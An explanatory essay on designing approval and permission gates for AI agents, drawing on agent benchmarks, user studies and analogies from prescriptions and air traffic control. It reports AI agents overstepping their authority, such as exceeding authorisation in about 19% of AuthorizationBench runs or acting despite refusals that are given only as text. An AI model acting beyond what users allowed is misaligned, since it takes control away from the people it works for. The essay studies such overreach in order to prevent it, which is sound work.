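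Revocation has to take effect at once, so the gate must check the current list at every call instead of a copy from the start of the session. Claude Code used to delay the `/permissions` command until the agent had finished its turn, so a user who saw something going wrong couldn't remove the permission in time. Since version 2.1.234, users can open the list while the agent is working, and any change applies from the next tool call. In an emergency, the user then needs only one deny rule and doesn't have to find the allow rule responsible, because a deny rule overrides every allow rule, however specific.

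But a revocation that takes effect from the next tool call is too late for a command that is already running. If Yue's agent had started one loop that trashed old emails until none were left, revoking its permission would have blocked its next command but not stopped the loop. The stop control also has to end running processes, including any that the agent started in the background. It may have to cancel jobs on remote services too, since a server can keep deleting after the program that requested the deletion has stopped.

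## When to ask, and how people answer

Ask rules and expiring permissions protect people by sending more decisions back to them. Each request takes some of the person's attention, and it helps only if they notice what is wrong with the action and the software then follows their answer. An agent that rarely asks will sometimes do things nobody wanted, but constant requests can lead people to click "yes" without reading.

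### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Researchers studied this trade-off long before language models could run commands. In a *mixed-initiative* system, the person can start an action directly, or the software can guess what they want and then offer it or do it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for such systems, several of which concern interruptions. For example, software should consider how disruptive a needless interruption would be, and when it is unsure, it should prefer to do less and do it correctly.

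Horvitz's test system, LookOut, worked with the email program Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz chooses among these options by *expected utility*, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then acting is worth

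*p* × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (value of an unwanted action).

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form as the one for acting. Comparing the three usually gives two thresholds of certainty. The software should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, the software needs to be more certain before it acts if an unwanted action would disturb someone concentrating on other work.

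Suppose an agent is considering a database migration. We assign invented values to the outcomes: a wanted migration is worth 10, an unwanted one is worth −40, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking subtracts 1. If the agent asks and always understands the reply, it gains 10 − 1 = 9 when the person wants the migration and loses 1 when they don't.

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted | Expected utility |
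|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −40 | 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40 |
| Ask | 9 | −1 | 9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing if 10*p* − 1 > 0, which means *p* > 0.10. It is better than acting if 10*p* − 1 > 50*p* − 40, which means *p* < 0.975. With these values, the agent should ask unless it is almost certain what the person wants.

### What a misread refusal costs

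Now suppose the person replies in free text and the model misreads 5% of refusals as consent. When the migration is unwanted, asking still costs 1, and there is also a 5% chance of losing 40:

−1 + 0.05 × (−40) = −3

The expected utility of asking becomes

9*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 3.

This is above zero only if *p* > 0.25, so the lower threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The upper threshold barely changes, from 0.975 to about 0.974. If there is a 20% chance that the person wants the migration, an agent with a reliable gate should ask, but an agent that might misread the answer should skip the migration without asking.

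The effect grows with the possible damage. If the damage from an unwanted migration is 4,000 instead of 40, then with a 5% misreading rate the value of asking is 210*p − 201, and the lower threshold rises to about 0.96. With a binding decision, the threshold stays at 0.10 however harmful the action is, because a refusal always stops the action. Asking for a reply that the model has to interpret is therefore least useful for the most dangerous actions, which are the ones people most want agents to ask about.

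Horvitz assigns one value to asking when the user wants the action and another when they don't, with no separate term for a misread reply. In its hands-free mode, LookOut asked questions aloud and accepted answers such as "yeah" and "do it", or "nah" and "go away". The missing term hardly mattered for LookOut, because a misheard answer only left the user with an unwanted draft appointment. If nobody answered, it apologised and disappeared, treating silence as a "no".

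The calculation also assumes that the agent can estimate *p* well, which current models don't always seem to do. In Pochampally's scenarios, they chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most human annotators would not have, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most annotators would have acted. They also ask less often when they carry out a task than when they judge one.

### Consent without understanding

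The example so far depends on the person knowing what they want and recognising it on the screen. Aviation researchers tested this assumption in the 1990s. Under *management by consent*, as with an approval request, an automated system proposes an action and can't carry it out until the operator agrees.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents. During each one, the pilots received a series of clearances (instructions from air traffic control), and the automation proposed ways to carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance contained goals that couldn't both be met. In others, the clearance was reasonable but the automation implemented it inappropriately.

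The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so consented to actions they should have stopped. Time pressure made this worse. They did particularly badly when the conflict was in how the automation implemented a clearance. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson's 1999 doctoral dissertation, reports the same pattern, but it probably draws on the same experiments.

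These were trained professionals whose consent was binding, but they did not always understand what they were agreeing to. Someone who approves a migration could make either kind of mistake. They might agree to a plan whose goals conflict, such as finishing before the nightly backup and also having a fresh backup to restore, or they might agree to a sensible plan without noticing `production` in the call. The second mistake resembles the conflicts that the pilots missed most often, and it is especially easy to make because the purpose of the action sounds right.

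An agent's user is usually under less time pressure than a pilot in descent. But the user may be answering between other tasks, and knows that the agent is idle until they reply.

### Agreeing on a plan first

One response is to involve the person earlier. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface in which the agent proposes a step-by-step plan, and the user edits and accepts it before the agent carries out any steps. The designers hypothesized that this *co-planning* would bring in the user's knowledge of how the task should be done and let the user watch the agent less closely afterwards. Magentic-UI also asks the user to approve some individual actions.

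Co-planning would suit the reply "Yes, but only on staging, and after tonight's backup". If the plan says "migrate the database", the user can change the step to "after tonight's backup, migrate staging" before any call is waiting for approval. But an accepted plan is still text that the model interprets, unless code compares each call with it. Planning can resolve a conflict between goals, but catching a faulty implementation requires an approval request for the actual call.

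In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but plans didn't help people as much with stopping or correcting such an action once it was visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that a moment required their judgement.

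Some developers already work this way without a special interface. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. An approval request covers only a small part of this oversight.

### Whether asking keeps agents within their authority

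AuthorizationBench, the set of 286 tasks based on real cases of overreach, tests what agents do when they can ask but don't have to. For each task, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, specify the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user did not authorise. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

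The sandbox doesn't block the forbidden actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them. If the agent asks, a simulated user accepts proposals within the agent's authority and refuses those outside it, but never volunteers where the boundary is.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations.

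| Comparison | Runs that exceeded the agent's authority | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% | < 0.001 |
| Ordinary pressure, or an attacker's planted text | 23.5% and 17.6% | 0.002 |
| Forbidden action directly harmful, or not | 17.9% and 20.8% | 0.12 |
| Low reasoning effort, or high | 19.3% and 19.1% | 0.77 |

The second and third rows compare matched pairs of tasks. "Ordinary pressure" means something in the instructions, files, messages or memory that could tempt an agent to go further, without anyone trying to mislead it. Thinking for longer made no overall difference, and agents were not significantly more restrained when the forbidden action would do harm.

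Agents asked before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. With every model and harness, agents overstepped less often in runs where they asked. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower in those runs.

Even so, this doesn't prove that asking prevented the overreach. The agents decided when to ask, so an agent that was already careful in a given run might have both asked more questions and committed fewer violations. Some tasks may also have made it more obvious both what to ask and where the boundary was. To test whether asking prevents overreach, an experiment would have to randomly assign agents to ask or not.

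The remaining 14.0% is roughly 300 runs in which the agent asked something and still exceeded its authority. The figure doesn't show how many of these agents had been refused, because a question about anything counted. But a refusal in this sandbox reached the agent only as text, and no gate enforced it.

Asking more questions doesn't always help either. In HAS-Bench, Wu and colleagues found that giving the human a larger role brought diminishing and sometimes negative returns. In one example, an agent must rebook a passenger on the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, it wrongly keeps the business cabin. As an equal partner, it asks about the cabin and gets the booking right. When the human leads, the booking is also right but takes 50% more turns.

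### How people answer with buttons and rules

Simulated users never get bored or click in a hurry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them.

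One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model passed to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They then answered the requests their rules produced.

| Action that nobody had requested | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved when the person's own rule was "ask" |
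|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. The last column excludes people who had chosen "never", which makes it look worse than it should. But across all seven actions for everyone who wrote rules, about 60% went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Yan's study can't show why, but people who have written a rule may feel that they have already taken care of the risk.

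How much an ask rule protects a person therefore depends on how they answer the approval request. Nobody had requested any of the actions in Yan's category of private information, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", though they couldn't know in advance which actions their rule would cover.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight is helpful, and a person can decide on the spot that they want it. Similarly, in 8 of 12 scenarios where the agent's action fell outside the user's request, most of Pochampally's annotators would still have let it act. Excluding the airport call, the group that reviewed every action accepted 32% of the unrequested ones. The day was also simulated, so nobody could lose money or files.

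*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, July 2026) evaluates six assistants that help a user manage an agent's permissions. It uses simulated users across a range of scenarios, which allows it to compare more designs than a study with human participants easily could. Involving the user improved privacy and security, help from the assistant reduced the user's mental effort, and no design was best everywhere. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. The simulations include permission fatigue, which affected the results. However, they can only show what would follow from an assumed amount of fatigue, and measuring the real amount requires human participants.

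### Typing compared with choosing

Typing a reply takes longer than pressing a button, and people may spend less time reading as a result. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports that people searching for live events in an experiment spent a larger share of their time composing queries and a smaller share inspecting results when they used a chat interface. Among chat users, those who spent a larger share of their time composing and waiting were more likely to pick one of the first ten events. The researchers call this "prompting fatigue".

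If the same thing happened with approval requests, a person working out how to phrase "only on staging, after tonight's backup" might look less carefully at the rest of the command. But searching for a concert is quite different from judging a tool call, and someone who writes a condition has at least thought about the action.

Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, although the designs blocked very different shares of the unrequested actions, so feeling in control is a poor measure of protection. It could be especially misleading for typed replies, because a person who has written a careful condition might well feel in control even if no code enforces it.

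Neither study tests enforcement of a typed reply. Yan's participants answered with buttons, and the people searching for events weren't giving permission for anything. To compare the two kinds of reply fairly, a study would have to record what the agent did after each answer, as well as how long the answer took and how the person felt about it.

### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It describes *approval fatigue* as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and offers auto mode's reviewer as a remedy.

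Frequent approval requests are likely to tire reviewers. Wang and colleagues point out that a single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget that each request draws on. By this reasoning, a gate that sends a reviewer five actions a day may protect them better than one that sends five hundred, even if the second misses nothing. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also reported that time and fatigue affect how closely they monitor an agent.

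But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove people aren't reading. If 93% of an agent's proposals are fine, a perfectly attentive person will accept 93% of them. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for its figure, and doesn't report how many accepted actions users would have refused after a careful look.

Yan's results show how little the overall rate reveals. People who approved each action accepted 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unrequested ones. Suppose they had supervised an agent that went beyond its task in only one of 18 requests:

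| How the person treats the one unrequested action | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Always refuses it | 89% |
| Accepts it 40% of the time, like Yan's participants | 91% |
| Always accepts it | 94% |

A completely careful person and a completely careless one would differ by less than six percentage points. That difference could easily go unnoticed in a product's records, because agents also vary in how often they propose something bad.

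Planted requests are a better test because the researcher knows that the right answer is "no". Anthropic gave planted requests to its paid testers, who weren't working on their own projects, and they refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the person in the earlier example approves 86.4% of unwanted migrations, the expected utility of asking falls to about 44.6*p* − 35.6. Asking is then the best option only if *p* is between roughly 0.80 and 0.82. This calculation assumes that the gate works perfectly, but asking is still almost worthless because the person so rarely refuses.

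To show that *fatigue* is the cause, a study would also have to show that attention falls as requests accumulate. It could plant similar requests early and late in a session, or give some people many more requests than others. Yan's experiment found no sign of this. The group that answered 18 requests accepted 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group that answered ten accepted 46%. But each session lasted about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough to cause fatigue.

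Sometimes people pay attention and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked an agent's programming work by running tests and inspecting the output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though the share of defects they found varied a lot. A planted request therefore has to be one that an attentive person would recognise as bad. Researchers can also ask afterwards what people noticed, as in *Are You Sure?* (2026), where participants do realistic tasks without knowing what the study measures and then answer a neutral question about whether anything in the agent's output seemed unusual.

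The information in the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often review works, but they suggest that sending fewer requests would solve only part of the problem.

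### Requiring a written reason

A designer might try to keep people attentive by making them write a reason before they approve. Psychologists call a step like this *cognitive forcing* because it makes a person think before accepting a suggestion. As some support for the general idea, Yan cites *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI when people use it to help make decisions.

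*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing a written reason, though it concerns manipulation by chatbots rather than approval requests. Some participants complete a drafting exercise before the conversation, and others get prompts to reflect during it, which they can dismiss immediately in one version but not in another. The experiment compares how often each group makes the decisions the AI steers them towards. The same design could test written reasons for approvals, with planted requests in place of the chatbot's manipulation.

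Requiring people to explain their approvals could make their decisions better or worse. Someone who has to explain why a migration should run on production may notice that it shouldn't. But they may also type "ok" or paste the same sentence every time, and the search experiment suggests that writing can distract people from what they are judging.

The value of requiring a reason also depends on the stakes. Suppose that 93% of requests are for wanted actions and that writing a reason is a loss of 2 units per request. If an unwanted action causes a loss of 40 units, the requirement is worthwhile only if it lowers the approval rate for unwanted actions by more than 71 percentage points (2 ÷ (0.07 × 40)). If the loss is 4,000 units, lowering that rate by one percentage point is enough. Requiring a reason for every file edit would therefore waste time, but requiring one for each production migration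 could be justified even if it rarely changed anyone's mind.

Only approvals should require a written justification. If people had to justify refusals, refusing would take more work than it does now, and a tired person might approve just to avoid writing. The text field also shouldn't look like a place to set conditions, because conditions written there wouldn't limit the approval.

A designer could instead ask the person to type the name of the database the migration will change, and have code compare that name with the call's target. If the person believed they were approving a change to staging but the call targeted `production`, they would type "staging" and the gate would block the call.

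## Fixed fields and free text in prescribing and air traffic control

Doctors and air traffic controllers have long sent instructions that combine fixed fields with free text, and researchers have counted many of the resulting errors. Software can process the fields, and a trained person reads the text. An approval request with buttons and a comment box is similar, except that a language model reads the comment.

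### Contradictions within a prescription

A doctor who prescribes a drug electronically picks values such as the dose and frequency from menus, so that software can process them. No menu covers every instruction, so the form also has a free-text box, which the pharmacist reads. *Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies* (Turchin, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an instruction to take a drug at least two hours apart from medicines that contain iron.

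One prescription can therefore contain two conflicting sets of directions. Palchuk and colleagues described this type of error in 2010. Turchin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, then looked for it in eight years of prescriptions from a hospital network in Massachusetts. They sampled 10,000 prescriptions with notes from each month, leaving out common notes that couldn't conflict with the fields, such as "take with food".

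A text-analysis program flagged contradictions in 18.4% of the sample. It missed about a quarter of real contradictions and raised some false alarms, but these errors seem to have roughly cancelled out. Two pharmacy students who checked 1,000 prescriptions by hand found 201 contradictions.

The rate is much lower if the count includes prescriptions without notes. In *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information* (Singh, Mani and colleagues, 2009), hospital pharmacists reported 532 contradictions among 55,992 new prescriptions (0.95%) over four months, most often in the dosage. About 20% of these errors, or roughly one in every 500 prescriptions, could have caused moderate to severe harm.

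Turchin and colleagues found two main causes of disagreement between the fixed fields and the free text. Some prescribers accept the default values in the fields and type the real prescription as free text. In other cases, the two agree at first, but someone later updates only one of them.

### One contradictory prescription, step by step

In an example from Turchin and colleagues, the fields say "1 capsule po tid", which means one capsule by mouth three times a day. The note says "take 2 tablets three times a day". Suppose the prescription is for 30 days:

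1. The prescribing software accepts both versions, because it can't compare a sentence with the menu values.
2. Any calculation by software uses the fields, which give 90 capsules. The note implies 180 tablets.
3. The pharmacist sees both versions and can't tell which one the doctor meant.
4. The pharmacist contacts the doctor, who decides.

*Impact of Illegible Prescriptions on Dispensing Practice*, a study of South African pharmacies, likewise states that staff who cannot read a prescription must check with the prescriber and never guess.

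A simpler rule, such as always following the field, would often give the wrong answer. In *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, a review of research on dispensing errors, a pharmacist describes software that automatically fills in "take one twice a day" for the antibiotic doxycycline. If the doctor typed different instructions in the note, the note is probably right. But the field is probably right when the note is an old one that the doctor forgot to remove. A technician in the same review describes such notes, including one that required an appointment before any refill on a prescription with a year of refills.

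Asking the doctor can take time. In *Reasons and Outcomes of Pharmacy-Initiated Communication with Medical Practices*, a German study of prescription problems in general, one pharmacy gave up after 24 hours without a solution, and another couldn't reach anyone about a patient who urgently needed to start treatment. Blocking an agent's action until the person clarifies their reply can cause similar delays, though a delayed migration rarely hurts anyone.

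The procedure also depends on the pharmacist noticing the note. According to *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists*, pharmacy staff sometimes miss notes. If that happened in the example, the patient would take one capsule at a time instead of the two tablets in the note.

A contradiction may even help if someone notices it. Turchin and colleagues mention earlier research in which contradictory prescriptions for warfarin, a blood thinner, seemed to go with less serious bleeding, possibly because the contradictions prompted pharmacists to talk to patients.

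### Changes to the prescription form

The hospital network changed its form several times to reduce contradictions, which let Turchin and colleagues estimate the effect of each change:

| Date | Change | Contradictory prescriptions per month, in a sample of about 10,000 | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Added "as directed" to the frequency menu | −196 | 0.0004 |
| January 2008 | Showed a warning when the cursor entered the notes box | −145 | 0.03 |
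| November 2008 | Added an unrelated button, as a control | +6 | 0.92 |
| June 2010 | Removed the warning, moved the notes box closer to the fields and sometimes placed the cursor in it | −36 | 0.57 |
| November 2010 | Added "as directed" to the dose menu and stopped placing the cursor in the notes box | −50 | 0.47 |

The two effective changes cut contradictions by about 11% and 8% of the average monthly number, so most contradictions remained. The study had no comparison group without the changes, so something else could have contributed to the drop, but the unrelated button had no effect, which makes a general trend less likely.

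Entering "as directed" in the frequency field keeps the field from contradicting the note, because it refers the reader to the note. Software then has no frequency to check, but this is a reasonable compromise when a pharmacist reads the note. An approval form with a "do what my note says" button would avoid contradictions in the same way, but the person's reply would then be entirely advisory.

The warning reminded doctors that the note shouldn't conflict with the fields. It appeared whenever they clicked in the box, because the software couldn't detect conflicts. These results suggest that a similar warning on an approval form would prevent only a small share of mistakes.

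### Standard messages between controllers and pilots

Pilots and controllers can exchange written messages through Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC), which is especially useful over oceans, beyond the range of ordinary radio. Most messages are standard phrases with values filled in, such as "CLIMB TO FL370" (a flight level of roughly 37,000 feet). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes guidance on how to use these messages.

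ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link (GOLD) Manual* (2016) gives reasons for using standard phrases. They reduce typing errors and misunderstandings and help non-native English speakers. Software can also process them. For example, an aircraft can load a new route into its flight computer for the crew to review, and the controller's system can update the flight plan.

A pilot's request to climb resembles an agent's approval request. The pilot sends "REQUEST CLIMB TO FL370", and the controller replies with a clearance, "UNABLE" or "STANDBY". If the controller sends a clearance, the crew must answer it too:

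| Reply from the crew | Meaning | Allowed for a standard clearance? | Allowed for free text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILCO | We understand and will comply | Yes | No |
| UNABLE | We can't comply | Yes | No |
| STANDBY | We will answer shortly | Yes | No |
| ROGER | We have received the message | No | Yes |

The last column applies to FANS 1/A, one of the main data link systems. ROGER means that the crew has read a message, but doesn't commit them to anything. If a controller types a yes/no question, the crew has to answer it in a separate message, because ROGER doesn't count as an answer.

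ICAO therefore tells controllers to generally avoid free text and keep it for emergencies and unusual situations. It also tells them not to use free text for anything that changes the airspace they must protect around an aircraft, or to imitate a standard instruction that needs a reply of WILCO or UNABLE, unless they combine it with a standard phrase that takes those replies. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for domestic flights, *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, are stricter and forbid control instructions in free text.

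ICAO also requires a controller who can grant only part of a request to answer UNABLE to all of it. If a pilot asks for a climb and a shortcut and the controller can grant only the shortcut, the controller must reply UNABLE and can then clear the shortcut in a separate message. This is much like denying an agent's call and then approving a corrected one.

Conditions that depend on each other have to stay together. In one of ICAO's examples, an aircraft may climb only if it also flies at Mach 0.80 or faster. If the controller sent the two instructions separately, the crew could accept the climb, start climbing and then reply UNABLE to the speed. ICAO therefore has the controller send both in one message, which the crew must accept or refuse as a whole. The two conditions in the reply about the migration also belong together.

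### How pilots misread a conditional clearance

A *conditional clearance* permits an action at a later time or place. For an aircraft at FL310 that may climb only after it reaches a point called MICKY, ICAO recommends this message:

- MAINTAIN FL310
- AT MICKY CLIMB TO FL350
- REPORT MAINTAINING FL350

The "MAINTAIN" line is there because crews sometimes overlook the condition and climb immediately. ICAO's *NAT OPS Bulletin 2017-002* (2021) warns that conditional clearances have a "disproportionately high error rate", and the GOLD manual tells controllers to use them only when necessary.

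*The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations* (Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost, 2019) collects accounts of such errors. One crew at FL310 asked to climb to FL350, and the controller cleared them to climb at a time about half an hour later. Both pilots read a printed copy of the message, missed the time and climbed at once. They blamed fatigue. The "MAINTAIN" line doesn't always prevent the error. Another crew received it but overlooked the start time and climbed several minutes early.

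Expectation seems to play a large part, because the pilots had asked for a higher level and then saw the one they wanted. They also see "CLIMB TO REACH [level] BY [time]", which allows an immediate climb, far more often than "AT [time] CLIMB TO [level]", which doesn't. In 2017, the three US oceanic centres sent the "BY" version 82,582 times and the "AT" version 1,918 times. An agent that has asked to run a migration is in a similar position when the reply starts with "yes", although nobody knows whether models make this error for the same reason.

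A standard phrase with its own field for the time didn't prevent these errors because nothing on the aircraft enforced the time. In 2019, according to Lennertz and colleagues, no airliner could load a conditional altitude clearance and carry it out when the condition was met. Some aircraft could remind the crew when to start, but none could stop them from starting early. Similarly, a "not before" field on an approval form wouldn't stop an agent from acting early unless a gate checked it.

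Premature climbs seem to be rare. New York's oceanic centre alone sent about 60,000 conditional clearances in 2017. That year, the North Atlantic region recorded 107 altitude deviations of 300 feet or more. Pilot error caused 46 of them, and only nine of those 46 involved a conditional clearance. The two areas don't match exactly and some deviations may go unreported, so these counts don't give an error rate.

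### WILCO and spoken read-back

When a controller gives a clearance by radio, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. If the controller says "at 22:08, climb to flight level 350" and the pilot repeats only "climb to flight level 350", the controller can correct the pilot before the aircraft climbs. Still, the pilot can mishear the clearance, and the controller can miss an error in the read-back.

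Replying WILCO removes the risk of garbled speech, but the crew no longer repeats the clearance, so the controller learns only that the crew believes it understood. In the report by Lennertz and colleagues, one crew replied WILCO after both pilots had misread the clearance, and nothing in that reply could have alerted the controller. An "Understood" button would have the same weakness, whereas a read-back of a compiled rule shows the person what the software will enforce.

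Of the 46 pilot errors in the North Atlantic in 2017, 26 involved data link, ten involved voice, and the medium was unknown for the other ten. These counts don't show that voice is safer, because Lennertz and colleagues didn't know how many clearances controllers gave by voice. But they cite earlier research in which one combination of conditions led to early climbs, especially when the clearance was sent by data link. They point out that text lacks the vocal stress a speaker can put on the important word.

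Canada's Gander oceanic centre moved in the other direction in December 2024, when it began to send changes to routes and levels by data link instead of voice, partly to reduce read-back errors. OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks Crew Confusion and Errors* describes later reports of confusion about how the centre issued the new routes and how crews entered them in their flight computers. An FAA notice, *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, quotes Gander as reporting more pilot errors and more work for controllers. The clearance procedures were also new, so data link may not be the main cause of these problems.

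Standard messages don't prevent simple misreadings either. ASRS's *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), an alert from a US system for reporting safety problems, describes a crew that misread the altitude in a departure clearance and flew at the wrong one.

### When two instructions disagree

If a written message and a spoken one conflict, ICAO tells the controller to clarify by voice. The FAA's domestic rules require controllers to use voice to override a data link clearance that the crew hasn't yet answered. If the clearance had several parts, the controller must restate all of it. The controller can cancel the written clearance only after the pilot has acknowledged the new one by voice.

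A stated rule doesn't always work in practice. In June 2025, a controller sent a United Airlines flight over the Atlantic a shortcut by data link and accidentally included a climb from FL340 to FL360. According to AeroInside's *United B772 and Fedex B772 over Atlantic on Jun 21st 2025*, the controller noticed immediately and told the crew by voice to stay at FL340 and disregard the message. About two minutes later, the aircraft was climbing, with an oncoming FedEx freighter at FL350. Whatever the reason, the spoken correction did not stop the written clearance from taking effect. If a person withdraws an approval, the software should therefore cancel the stored approval, not just add a message saying it no longer applies.

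In most approval forms, the button overrides the comment, even when someone approves an action and writes a limit on it in the comment. A better rule would be to hold the action if either the button or the comment restricts it, and then ask the person what they meant, much as a pharmacist calls the doctor about an unclear prescription.

To apply this rule, software has to interpret the comment and detect the conflict. A model could do this fairly safely if it could hold actions but not release them. A false alarm would mean the person had to answer another question, and a missed conflict would leave them no worse off than without the check. Turchin and colleagues suggest checking prescriptions for contradictions as doctors write them. Their program would have missed about a quarter of the contradictions, and about one in six of its warnings would have been false. A current language model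 would probably do better.

The error rates from medicine and aviation can't predict how often agents would act on the wrong instruction. A pharmacist who notices a contradiction knows to stop, and two pilots can check each other's reading, but a model might pick one interpretation and act on it within seconds. However, the model receives the whole comment every time, whereas pharmacy staff may never look at a note. The prescription studies are more informative about the person writing the reply, since they show that even trained professionals often contradict their own selections when a form also lets them write free text. Approval forms usually have fewer fields and defaults than prescriptions, so contradictions might be less common there.

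### Using notes to find missing fields

Notes can also show designers which fields a form lacks. Surescripts, which runs a network that carries prescriptions to US pharmacies, says the notes field is for information that has no field of its own. It led a study published in 2016 of how prescribers use the notes field. The researchers examined 26,341 of the roughly three million notes prescribers sent in one week of November 2013.

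Only 28.6% of the notes were appropriate. Of the content in those notes, 47.3% would have fitted into new fields that were already approved in the prescribing standard but not yet available in software. This suggests that designers can learn which fields are missing from what people repeatedly type.

But people may not use new fields. Another 66.1% of the notes contained information that already had its own field, and about a fifth of that information was directions that conflicted with those in the directions field. The remaining 5.3% of notes were irrelevant to the pharmacist.

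Pharmacies can receive a separate electronic message that cancels a prescription, but some doctors type the cancellation in a new prescription instead. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* examined 1.4 million new prescriptions from a week in November 2016 and found 9,735 (0.7%) with such instructions, mostly in the notes. More than a third involved high-risk drugs or drugs with easily confused names. Software processes the new prescription but not the typed cancellation, so if nobody acts on the note, the patient may receive both the old drug and the new one.

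Controllers have also gained more standard phrases over time. ICAO's *Guidance Material for ATS Data Link Services in NAT Airspace* (2009) added "LEAVE [flight level] AT OR BEFORE [time]" to its list of prewritten free-text messages, which at least keeps the wording consistent. In *CPDLC Free Text Messages* (2019), South Africa's air navigation company ATNS reported that its new system had more standard messages than the old one, so controllers could rely less on free text.

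A company that makes an agent could review the comments on its approval requests in the same way. If many people write "only on staging", the form should have a menu for the target. If many write "after the backup", it needs a way to delay the call until a chosen job succeeds. Both features have to be quick to use. The Massachusetts hospitals already had special forms for doses that change over time, but doctors rarely used them, probably because typing a note was faster.
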